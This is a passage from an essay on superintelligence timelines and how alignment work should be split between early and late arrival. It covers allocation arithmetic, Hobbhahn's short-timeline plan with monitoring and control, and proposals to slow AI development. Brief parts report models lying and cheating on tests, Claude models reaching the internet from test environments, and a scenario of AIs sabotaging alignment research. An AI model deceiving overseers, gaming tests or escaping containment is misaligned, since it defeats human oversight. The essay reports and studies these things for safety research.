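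None of this proves that human researchers would do better by 2030, since they face the same questions and would get through much less work. Bowkis and colleagues want AI to learn these difficult judgements too, either by training on similar tasks with known answers or by breaking each judgement into smaller ones that people can assess. They consider both approaches unsolved.

### What alignment researchers expect

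Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors and the institute's former chief scientist, gives about a 50% chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving (2026) writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Glavred's Russian-language news report, *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, quotes him as saying that he used to answer "10–90%" and eventually just took the middle. His 50% therefore mostly reflects how little anyone knows. He expects the main disagreements to last until it is too late to change course.

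Paul Christiano also speaks of a coin flip, but he is referring to roughly even odds of an AI takeover if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real risk is much lower because they won't do this, and he thinks some people might survive a takeover. He worries that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that punishing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial", and his research group is working on a theoretical backup in case they fail completely.

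Leike is more hopeful, arguing in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He had been unsure whether alignment would survive the great expansion of reinforcement learning, which might have taught models to pursue their own goals and hide them. Early models trained this way, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did lie and cheat on tests, but he has become more optimistic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Eastern Eye. Both could be right, since alignment may be solvable even if no one is on track to solve it in time.

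In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of the AI researchers asked also judged alignment harder than other problems in AI, although they did not generally think it more valuable to work on at the time. They were not asked how many years it would take to solve.

The time needed to solve alignment is not fixed. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

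## How much effort should go to the scenario in which superintelligence comes by 2030?

If the danger depends on people's effort as much as Greenblatt thinks, it matters which timeline they prepare for. Tests that a company can run next spring could matter a great deal if superintelligence comes in 2029 but hardly at all if it comes in 2045. A research field that takes fifteen years to build is useful only if superintelligence is at least that far away. Anyone who allocates money or staff is therefore making an assumption about when superintelligence will come, even without a forecast.

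### Probability times leverage

The value of working on a scenario depends on its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good one more unit of effort does if that scenario turns out to be the true one. Someone who gives superintelligence by 2030 a 30% chance could devote 30% of their effort to it, but this would ignore leverage, and the same work may do more good in one scenario than in another.

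The leverage of extra work falls as effort accumulates, because people usually do the most useful work first. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of effort raises the chance by the same amount. This is reasonable when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose alignment could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and the true figure is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by the same amount but takes ten times as much work.

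On this assumption, the good that one more unit does is proportional to 1 divided by the effort already there. Let *p* be the probability of the early scenario and *x* its share of the effort. Let *L* be its relative leverage, meaning how many times as much good a doubling of effort does there as in the later scenario. Moving a little effort to the early scenario gains *pL*/*x* and loses (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*). At the best split the gain equals the loss, since otherwise moving some effort would help. Rearranging gives:

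***x*/(1 − *x*) = *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*)**

Each scenario's share is therefore proportional to its probability times its leverage.

| Chance of superintelligence by 2030 | Share if early work has half the leverage | Share if leverage is equal | Share if early work has twice the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Someone who gives superintelligence by 2030 a 50% chance but thinks early work has half the leverage should put less effort into that scenario than someone who gives it a 30% chance but thinks early work has twice the leverage. Going from half to twice the leverage changes the split as much as going from a 20% to a 50% chance. Disagreement about leverage can therefore matter as much as disagreement about dates, although people have paid far more attention to dates, as Delaney points out in *What timelines to act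 on*.

The shares in the table assume that success rises with the logarithm of effort. Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change his conclusions substantially. With a 10% chance and twice the leverage, the early scenario's share is 18% in the table. It would be 5% if success rose with the square root of effort, and 32% if the value of one more unit of effort fell with the square of the effort already there. The faster returns diminish, the closer the best split is to even.

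### Why early work might count for more

The usual argument is that the early scenario gets too little work. If superintelligence comes in 2029, most of the people who will ever get to work on alignment are already doing so, whereas an arrival in 2045 would leave time for many others to join them.

Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and each doubling of effort does equal good in the early and later scenarios. Suppose also that future researchers will do three times as much work on the later scenario as today's researchers can do in total. Today's researchers should then spend 40% of their time on the early scenario, rather than 10%, because future researchers will do most of the work on the later one.

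Cotton-Barratt tried to estimate the size of this effect in 2015. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, and that work on it would be 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what would help. They also expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total. An extra hour on the early problem was then about three times as valuable as one on the later problem, even though early arrival was much less likely:

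**0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3**

His colleagues disagreed enormously, however. Multiplying the lowest answers to each question gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more work later, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when the deadline comes. With logarithmic returns, that increase is worth the same whenever the deadline is. But a small field is easier to enlarge by 1%, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already had. The median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much. Since 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable in this model. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models, and that together they weakly favoured more work on early arrival. His early period ran until 2035,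 so his numbers don't apply directly to superintelligence by 2030.

Delaney adds that people can plan better for a world that looks like today's. If superintelligence comes by 2030, it will probably come from language models at existing companies. If it comes after a long lull and from some other kind of AI, it is much less clear what anyone should do about it now.

A higher risk of catastrophe is a weaker reason to favour the early scenario than it seems. Delaney notes that people who think AI will probably go well may expect most of the danger to come if superintelligence arrives unusually early, and so should work on that case, while people who think AI will probably go badly may see most of their hope in a later arrival and should work on that instead.

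Both conclusions make sense if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort grows. On a standard S-curve, a little extra effort raises the chance about five times as much at even odds as it does at 5% or 95%. Take the earlier invented chances that alignment is ready in time (5% in 18 months, 25% in four years and 60% in ten). Extra effort would then raise the chance of success about a fifth as much in the 18-month scenario as in the ten-year one, and nearly four fifths as much in the four-year scenario. Anyone who thinks alignment is hopeless by 2030 should therefore put little effort into aligning an early superintelligence, however likely it is.

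### MacAskill and Taylor's reply

In January 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor questioned whether early scenarios have more leverage than later ones, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. They compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. This milestone comes before superintelligence, but they expect a faster takeoff if it is reached early, so superintelligence by 2030 is closest to their 2027 scenario.

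They accept that early scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, but argue that a later date gives effort time to compound. Money earns returns, researchers train others, and what people learn in one year helps them choose better work in the next. A footnote to the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, gives growth rates for effective altruism, a movement that has funded and staffed much of AI safety. Its membership grew by 10% to 20% a year between 2015 and 2020. The money pledged to it grew by 24% a year until 2021, excluding funds from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed.

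If the field grows by 10% a year, people would do about nine times as much work over the next 20 years as over the next five, and at 25% about 42 times as much. This makes money spent now on recruiting and training more valuable if superintelligence comes late. It also makes an ordinary hour of research on the later scenario less valuable, because many other people will contribute. Growth is therefore a reason for people who build up the field to focus on the later scenario, and for researchers to focus on the early one.

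MacAskill and Taylor argue, more originally, that preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, is worth only as much as the future it saves. To compare possible futures, they each estimated the chance that a world without a takeover would avoid four other failures and go about as well as possible. Each estimate in the table assumes the world has avoided the failures in the rows above. Taylor's estimate comes first and MacAskill's second.

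| | Automated by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They don't fix on bad ideas too early or fail to cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
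| **Relative value of the future** | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both put the highest value on a future saved in the 2035 scenario. If superintelligence comes very early, a small group is more likely to seize power during a fast takeoff. If it comes very late, China is more likely to lead, which both expect to concentrate power more than American leadership would. Their totals differ by a factor of three or more, but only the ratios between dates matter for choosing which scenario to work on. A future saved in the 2035 scenario is worth 29% more than one saved in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's numbers, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore work on the 2027 scenario instead only if they could cut the risk there by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

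These numbers are fragile. Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, and using 0.16 reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the third and fourth rows, where the questions are hardest. Without those rows, MacAskill's figure for that advantage would fall from 54% to about 6%, and he felt "particularly un-confident" about the fourth row.

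The pair call the work a rough research note and many of the inputs "illegible guesses", and they admit that "creating these estimates on a different day" could have put 2027 first. Before the exercise, they expected the latest dates to have the most valuable futures. They consider the idea of counting the value of the future more important than their numbers.

That idea changes the split modestly. Suppose doubling effort reduces the risk of takeover twice as much in the early scenario, but the future it saves is worth less by the ratios above. The early scenario's leverage is then about 1.3 to 1.55 instead of 2. With a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2030, the early scenario's share of effort falls from 46% to between 36% and 40%.

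MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. Experienced people who can start immediately should concentrate on the earlier part of that range. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for about 2045 for people trying to improve a future without an AI takeover, for example by making it harder for a few people to seize power. That work is useful only if humans survive and stay in control, which both think is more likely if AI comes late.

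The argument for funders has already weakened a little. It relies partly on the hope that a slower takeoff would let them use large numbers of AI systems as researchers. Agents like Anthropic's already let funders buy some of this help cheaply, but only for work whose results a computer can score.

A forum reader agreed with the pair and suspected that social pressures lead the AI safety community to neglect medium and long timelines. Two months later, a commenter on an essay by Toby Ord raised a sharper objection.

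### Planning for many dates at once

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than hold short or long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, and many are very uncertain themselves. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. In March 2026, his median year was 2038, and he gave an 80% chance that such AI was between three and a hundred years away.

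Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, had a forecast that covered a wide range of dates at the time. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts implied a 28% chance of its arriving in the present American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later ones. According to that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, but planning for only one period carries a similar risk under any forecast that gives several periods a substantial chance.

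These periods call for different preparations. Ord thinks that by 2035 the leading companies may have changed, China may be making its own advanced chips, and unemployment caused by AI may have transformed the politics of regulation. Plans that depend on access to today's executives would then be less useful, and policies that look impossible now might pass. He also warns that people who predict imminent upheaval could lose their credibility just when it matters.

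Some of the most valuable projects take years. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have its full effect, including the time to write it and find readers. He gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book would keep about 80% of its value. A project with a five-year delay then needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as one with immediate results to be an equally good choice. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time. He adds that early work may be more neglected, which can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

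Ord still wants governments and universities to prepare much more for an early date. But he is concerned that some people who already specialise in AI safety may have gone from preparing for an early date to assuming one. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what these specialists are all working on.

The commenter who objected liked much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argued that people do better work when they can picture the situation concretely. He also expected work aimed at early dates to carry over well to later ones, but not the reverse.

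The allocation rule ignores the possibility that early work is also useful if superintelligence comes later, which can change the answer more than leverage does. With a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and twice the leverage for early work, the rule gives early work 46% of the effort. The best share rises to 62% if a quarter of all early work is also useful in the later scenario, and to 92% if half of it is, provided that later work does nothing for the early scenario. MacAskill and Taylor agree that people who prepare for an early date could move to other problems if that date passes. But they point out that some work for later dates can't wait, and a 92% share for early work would leave very little effort for it.

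Delaney weighs similar considerations and concludes that people "should perhaps be focusing on 30th percentile timelines". Your 30th-percentile date is the date by which you think there is a 30% chance that the milestone will have been reached. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2040, with the added probability spread evenly over those ten years, would plan around spring 2034 instead of the end of 2040.

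Delaney reaches the 30% by weighing reasons rather than by using a formula. He lists four reasons to favour earlier dates, including that they are neglected and that plans can change if AI takes longer. He lists five for later dates, including the time junior people need to gain influence and the hope of a government more willing to regulate. He finds the case for earlier dates somewhat stronger. He accepts that a single percentile is a simplification, and that the right method would add up an action's effects across all dates, weighted by their probability.

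### Who should prepare for which date

A split of 46% to 54% applies to the community's effort as a whole. Dividing each person's week that way would be wasteful, because people differ in what they can do and how soon.

Two people who agree on the chance of superintelligence by 2030 may still have good reason to work on different scenarios. Suppose a researcher at an AI company and a university student both put that chance at 30%. The researcher can do ten units of good in the early scenario by improving the tests for the next model, or three in the later scenario by working on theory. The student can do one unit of good in the early scenario by leaving university to help with a project, or six in the later one by finishing a doctorate. The researcher's expected results are 3 units from early work and 2.1 from later work (0.3 × 10 and 0.7 × 3), and the student's are 0.3 and 4.2. With these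 numbers, the researcher should choose the early scenario and the student the later one for any shared forecast between 23% and 86%.

Delaney and Forethought give advice along these lines for several groups.

| Who | Dates to concentrate on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | Very early | They can affect how their employer builds and tests its next models |
| Officials in key government jobs | Very early | They already have influence, and others won't have time to gain it |
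| Experienced researchers outside the companies | Early | They can start without training |
| Large funders | Around 2035 | New organisations need time before they can use large sums well |
| School and university students | Later | Most of their influence will come later in their careers |
| People building up AI safety research in China | Later | The work is slow, and China is more likely to lead if AI comes late |

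The groups are broad, and a student who can already do useful alignment research belongs with the researchers. The same reasoning applies to spending. Forethought's examples of work that suits later dates include outreach to teenagers and support for junior politicians, who may hold senior office a decade later. Detailed plans for using existing safety methods are most valuable if advanced AI comes soon.

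Ord supports this kind of specialisation. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he accepted that work aimed at early dates has advantages, since it is more concrete and more neglected, and it prepares for when society will be least ready. But he rejected the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He thinks people can reasonably focus on one period, as long as they don't treat that timing as certain and others cover the remaining periods.

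### A reader who changed her mind in November

A reader who gave superintelligence by 2030 a 15% chance in October 2026 might have raised it to 40% after the METR report and the forecasts that followed. If she thinks work on either scenario has equal leverage, the early scenario's share of effort rises from 15% to 40%. If she thinks work on the early scenario has twice the leverage, its share rises from 26% to 57%. If she thinks it has half the leverage, the share rises from 8% to 25%.

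Her forecast has changed a lot, but her view of leverage affects the early share just as much. At a forecast of 40%, changing the leverage of early work from half to twice raises the early share by 32 points, from 25% to 57%. If she thinks early work has twice the leverage, her new forecast raises the share by 31 points.

The shares apply to everyone's combined effort, so what a researcher should do next also depends on what others are doing. Suppose she believes that early work has twice the leverage, which makes 57% the right share for the early scenario, but the community already devotes 70% of its effort to it. An extra hour of work on the later scenario would then do about 1.75 times as much expected good as an extra hour on the early one. If many people changed their forecasts in November and all switched projects, the early scenario could have too many people within months, even if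 each person had updated correctly. Delaney suggests studying how the community divides its effort between timelines. Without such a study, a researcher can only guess which scenario needs more people.

Her new forecast also makes slow projects less attractive. A book that takes five years would keep roughly 60% of its value, down from 85%, so it would have to be about 1.7 times as valuable as a project that delivers its value immediately to be equally worthwhile. Many marginal projects would fall short of that threshold, though an exceptional one could still meet it.

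Moving people is also disruptive, and her forecast could change again. If a community of 1,000 people shared her views and early work had twice the leverage, about 310 of them would have to switch to the early scenario. If new evidence took her back to 15% next spring, the same number would have to switch back. A researcher can change experiments in a few weeks and return to the old ones later, but a university that closes a doctoral programme may need years to rebuild it. She should therefore move the people who can easily move back, and direct new money towards the early scenario, before closing anything that took years to build.

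## Which alignment research still makes sense if time is short?

Someone who has decided how much effort the early scenario deserves still has to choose a project. For example, six researchers might spend a year building tests to catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested, and a company might use those tests on its models of late 2027. Another six might spend ten years, until the end of 2036, developing a theory of what it means for an AI to have a goal and how to verify that a more capable successor has the same one.

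Alignment researchers disagree about whether to prioritize the tests, which look like the obvious choice if superintelligence comes by 2030. Some think the date should hardly affect what they work on, and others think the theory keeps much of its value because AI could finish it.

### A plan for the early date

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, tries to write a plan for an imagined company. The company tells him that it will build AGI by 2027 and will follow his plan, but will accept no more than three months' delay. His median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company in 2027, and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year later. He asked people who expected later dates only to accept that this timeline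 was plausible, with a chance of perhaps 10% or more, which he thought was enough to require a plan.

Hobbhahn set two minimum goals for an AI company. It must stop anyone from stealing its models, and it must ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not scheming successfully. That AI could then do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and the company would use the results to make the next system safe. He deliberately assumed no breakthroughs in alignment, no major treaties or laws, and AI built in much the same way as in 2025.

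The plan has two layers. The first contains what Hobbhahn considered essential: readable and honest written reasoning, close monitoring of that reasoning and the model's actions, a better understanding of scheming, good tests and strong security. It also includes control, an approach developed at Redwood Research in which researchers assume that a model is scheming and try to get useful work out of it without letting it do harm. The second layer contains better alignment training, basic research into how models work internally, published safety plans and a strong safety culture.

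The testing project belongs in the first layer. Hobbhahn guessed that building good tests for monitoring and control takes at least as much work as inventing the methods. The theory programme is poorly suited to a short timeline. Hobbhahn wanted fundamental research to continue, but he thought it too risky to work out the fundamentals first with two or three years left.

Companies have since done some of what Hobbhahn asked. He wrote in January 2025 that nobody had tried very hard to build good monitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI models to check the work of their agents. He also wanted companies to keep models' reasoning readable, even at twice the cost in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones. But OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Hobbhahn's plan allows for this by making control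 the main defence when people can't read a model's reasoning.

Hobbhahn's timetable has held up unevenly. He expected AI to do eight-hour machine learning tasks reliably in 2026, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at most real research tasks of four to eight hours. Yet the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the year he gave for a similar milestone.

In the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*, one reader pointed out that Hobbhahn had left out much of the work that might get governments involved. Another thought that readable reasoning and monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first such AI from scheming successfully, even without control as a second defence. Hobbhahn conceded that missing one essential item wouldn't necessarily lead to catastrophe, and said he meant that the risk would be well above what he would accept. This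 makes the testing project easier to justify, because if each item lowers the risk somewhat, good tests are worth having even at a company with poor security.

Another objection is to planning around dates that nobody can forecast well. titotal criticised the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, arguing that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong justification. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares the scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help people prepare even though nobody can predict the course of the war. Hobbhahn's 10% threshold rests on similar reasoning. This reasoning is a good argument for having a plan, but it doesn't show how many researchers should work on that plan.

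### Whether the date changes the choice

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022) that most researchers can ignore when AGI will arrive. He estimated that building the best available alignment idea into a model, testing it and deploying it would take about 18 months at most. Until takeoff is that close, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding of the problem. Whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away may greatly affect the chance of survival, but on this view it rarely affects what a researcher should do next. For recruitment and training, he set the threshold at which timelines start to matter at about five years, because a new researcher may need three to five years of study before making important progress.

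Wentworth's argument doesn't automatically favour the theory programme. He allowed that experiments might be the best way to understand the problem, so the testing project could qualify if it teaches researchers something lasting about models. He would also be suspicious of a programme that produced nothing useful until its tenth year. In his view, the foundational progress that matters comes from solving problems that block many approaches at once, so each solution should help several approaches straight away. His work on abstraction began as theory about agents, but he thought it might also help people interpret what happens inside a model.

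The exception for very short timelines has become much more important since 2022, when Wentworth wrote that most forecasters were very confident that takeoff would not start within 18 months. Eighteen months from December 2026 is mid-2028, and some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research before then. By Wentworth's reasoning, anyone who gives this a substantial chance should want people to start putting the best existing ideas into practice. Someone who is confident that takeoff won't start before 2040 can still follow his original advice.

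The 18-month estimate is uncertain. Wentworth told a commenter that if putting an idea into practice took five years, he would care about the chance of takeoff within five years. He agreed that automation could shorten the period, which would give researchers longer to look for better ideas. But a company also needs time to test a new method and decide whether to use it, and faster coding does little to speed that up.

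Daniel Paleka replied that the date AGI arrives is closely tied to whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones. Methods for studying the inside of a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a lot, but wanted people to investigate that question directly. Adam Jermyn answered that evidence about the date can also be evidence about the design. For example, if the world lost the ability to make chips, AGI would come later and researchers would have more time to invent a different design.

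The date matters more for policy than for research, because some policy measures are very expensive. Zach Stein-Perlman warned that readers might apply Wentworth's claim about research to everything. Steven Byrnes pointed to comments by Carl Shulman, who had argued that if AGI is twice as likely within ten years, it can be worth spending twice as much on a measure for that period, because the money is twice as likely to be useful. Wentworth considered one such measure, buying up the world's AI chips or the companies that make them. He expected manufacturers to increase production within about two years and new companies to enter the market within about five, so the purchase would make sense only if AGI were very close.

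That answer works for measures whose effects wear off quickly, but not for projects that take many years to produce results. If people have to finish the theory programme themselves and it yields nothing before 2036, it is worthless if superintelligence comes in 2030 and could be very valuable if it comes in 2045. Whether to start it then depends on whether we have four years or 19. Wentworth can avoid this conclusion only because he expects good theory to produce useful results along the way.

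Another reply, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, accepts most of Wentworth's premises but gives more weight to an early surprise, putting the chance of a sudden, explosive takeoff within five years at about 5%. It concludes that mentoring and slow sequential research are worth less than Wentworth thought. It calls for a secure environment where developers could run safety tests on any new model, including one with an unfamiliar design. People will need such an environment eventually, so building it early wastes little. The post expresses confidence that testers could safely contain even a mildly superintelligent AI. The incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments give some reason to doubt this, though they also show why better containment is needed.

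### Leaving unfinished work for AI researchers

Long-term research may still be worth starting if time is short, because AIs may be able to continue it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that people can hand over even a very incomplete line of research once there are AIs that can do research. The better people understand the problem by then, the better they can direct the AIs. Without that earlier work, they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Nesov's argument covers subjects such as agent foundations, the theory of what goals and decisions are, which may have no practical use for decades if only humans work on them.

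Hobbhahn had similarly suggested that, with little time left, researchers might do almost nothing but conceptual work and write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out. He added that he hadn't thought it through and that the counterarguments might be overwhelming.

Starting from human proposals did not help the automated researchers studied by Chen and colleagues, which is slight evidence against the idea. But those agents had a score to guide them. A theory of goals has no such score, so a good statement of the problem could help much more. Without a score, the AI's answer would also be much harder to check.

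Charbel-Raphaël replied to Nesov that an early date probably still makes long-term research about ten times less useful. He argued that theory takes time away from monitoring and policy, and that a mistaken theory could send the AI in the wrong direction. He also suspected that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it lets them continue their work.

How much this matters depends on how likely AI is to take over research before the programme ends. Suppose the completed theory is worth 100 units and AI has an 80% chance of taking over first. The programme is then worth 20 units on average if unfinished work has no value, 28 if it keeps a tenth of its value and 60 if it keeps half. If the chance is only 30%, those values are 70, 73 and 85. Nesov's argument therefore makes the most difference to theorists who expect AI to take over research soon, and they have to judge whether unfinished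 work would keep closer to a tenth of its value or a half.

Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that preparing research for AIs to finish calls for different priorities from planning for humans to finish it. Someone has to choose to assign AIs to the problem, and a company probably never will if its leaders don't respect that line of research. Theorists should therefore try to make their work credible and agree on how it would reduce the risk. They should also prepare to supervise AI agents, since companies may want human experts for that during takeoff.

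Wentworth instead expected at least one AI company to keep selling access to nearly its best models, so outside researchers could pursue whatever they liked. He thought theorists should learn to use AI researchers well themselves. Other commenters replied that companies control the computing power and might stop selling their best models. They added that even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders far behind if progress is fast enough. Later events partly support both views. Companies still release powerful models, but Anthropic finished training three unreleased ones between July and October 2026.

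Jurkovic also advised leaving projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much faster. Suppose a project needs 20 months of coding and four months of other work from one researcher, and AI will make coding five times as fast 16 months from now. If she starts now and uses the AI as soon as it arrives, she finishes in about 21 months. If she waits for the AI, she finishes in 24 months but spends only eight of them on the project. Waiting delays the result by about three months and frees more than a year of her time for theory. Waiting would be a mistake for the testing project, because a company needs its results before it releases next year's models.

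Another commenter thought the most important preparation was a way to verify an approach before handing it over, along with evidence about whether it could ever work. The theory programme would therefore spend its first two years writing exact definitions, a list of open problems and, for each problem, examples that any correct solution must get right. Six people could have that ready in 2028 even if they had proved nothing important.

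### How the value of research changes with the date

Few kinds of work are completely useless at the wrong date, but some lose most of their value.

| When the work is useful | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At any date | A secure environment for testing new models | Every new model needs safety tests, and developers can keep using the environment when designs change |
| Mostly if superintelligence comes early | Monitors tuned to the written reasoning of one company's current models | They can be ready within months, but a new design could make them obsolete |
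| Mostly if it comes late | Training a student who needs five years before making important progress | AI might be doing the research before the student is ready |

The testing project falls between the first two rows. Its test questions will go out of date within a year or two, partly because newer models may learn to recognise them. The researchers' skill at designing tests and their findings about how models behave when watched should last longer. A project that publishes its methods and keeps fresh questions in reserve is therefore a safer choice for someone unsure of the date. This carry-over is also why the best share for early work rises so sharply under the allocation rule.

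The theory programme could end up in the first row or the last, depending on how the team organises it. If the team publishes usable results every year and states its open problems clearly, other people or AIs can take over at any point. If everything depends on one proof in the tenth year, the programme is worthwhile only if superintelligence arrives late.

### If the handover fails

Nesov's argument assumes that the AI researchers will honestly try to solve the problem people give them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland describes how this assumption fails in the AI 2027 scenario. People at the leading company notice signs that its AIs are sabotaging alignment research, but a committee of officials and company staff votes to continue. The AIs then do all the research on the next generation and align it to their own goals rather than people's.

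If the AIs expected to finish a theory of alignment were misaligned, the unfinished theory would be worth almost nothing. They could even complete it in a way that looked convincing but left out whatever would expose them. Most of the harm would come from relying on misaligned researchers, which could happen with or without a human theory, but a familiar theory might make people trust the result more. Honest AI researchers could also fail if they made mistakes that nobody could recognise.

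The theorists can reduce this danger by leaving ways to check the answer, but those checks would have to work against an AI that knows about them. One of Nesov's commenters suggested that people reserve some subjects for themselves, such as how to hide information from an AI and questions whose answers are especially hard to judge.

A handover can also succeed without anyone being sure that it will. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the company slows down briefly and switches to a safer way of building AI. Its next AIs turn out to be aligned, but the company has only a few months to test them and cannot be certain that they are.

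The theorists therefore have a direct interest in the testing project. If a failed handover would make their unfinished work worthless, then raising the chance of a sound one from 40% to 60% would increase the work's expected value by 50%. Better tests could do this by helping the company fix its models, and might add more value than two more years of theory.

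## Should some of the effort go into slowing AI development?

Researchers can use the time before superintelligence to develop better tests and well-stated theory, but people could also try to extend that time by slowing development. The earliest forecasts leave this possibility out. The dates Lifland and colleagues gave in both August and November 2026 hold only if nobody deliberately slows development.

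In July, their group, the AI Futures Project, also published a scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but it would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance by the end of 2030 if companies go at full speed, and 10% if governments enforce a slowdown. If she thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, her overall forecast is 38%. Raising the chance of a slowdown to 50% would bring her forecast down to 30%, even with no new evidence about AI.

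### What people have proposed

Some people want to ban superintelligence for now. The Center for AI Safety reported that over 50,000 people had signed a 2025 statement from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute calling for a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Its supporters accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI, because they think a race is more dangerous.

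The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was much milder. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, which they said the world lacks. They wanted to be able to slow down later, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

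In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down now. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. He believes a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. His plan is to place outside evaluators inside every leading company, have democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and try to reach an agreement with China. In November he also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

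*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published a week after the employees' letter, has the most detailed terms. It contains four options the US government could impose on its own.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | It is only a stopgap, and companies could stockpile training data for later |
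| Fixed shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less capable |
| Older models only | Companies may use a model for AI research only nine months after its training ends | Auditors must be able to recognise AI research |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors hold each company below a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | It relies on judgement, and companies will put pressure on the assessors |

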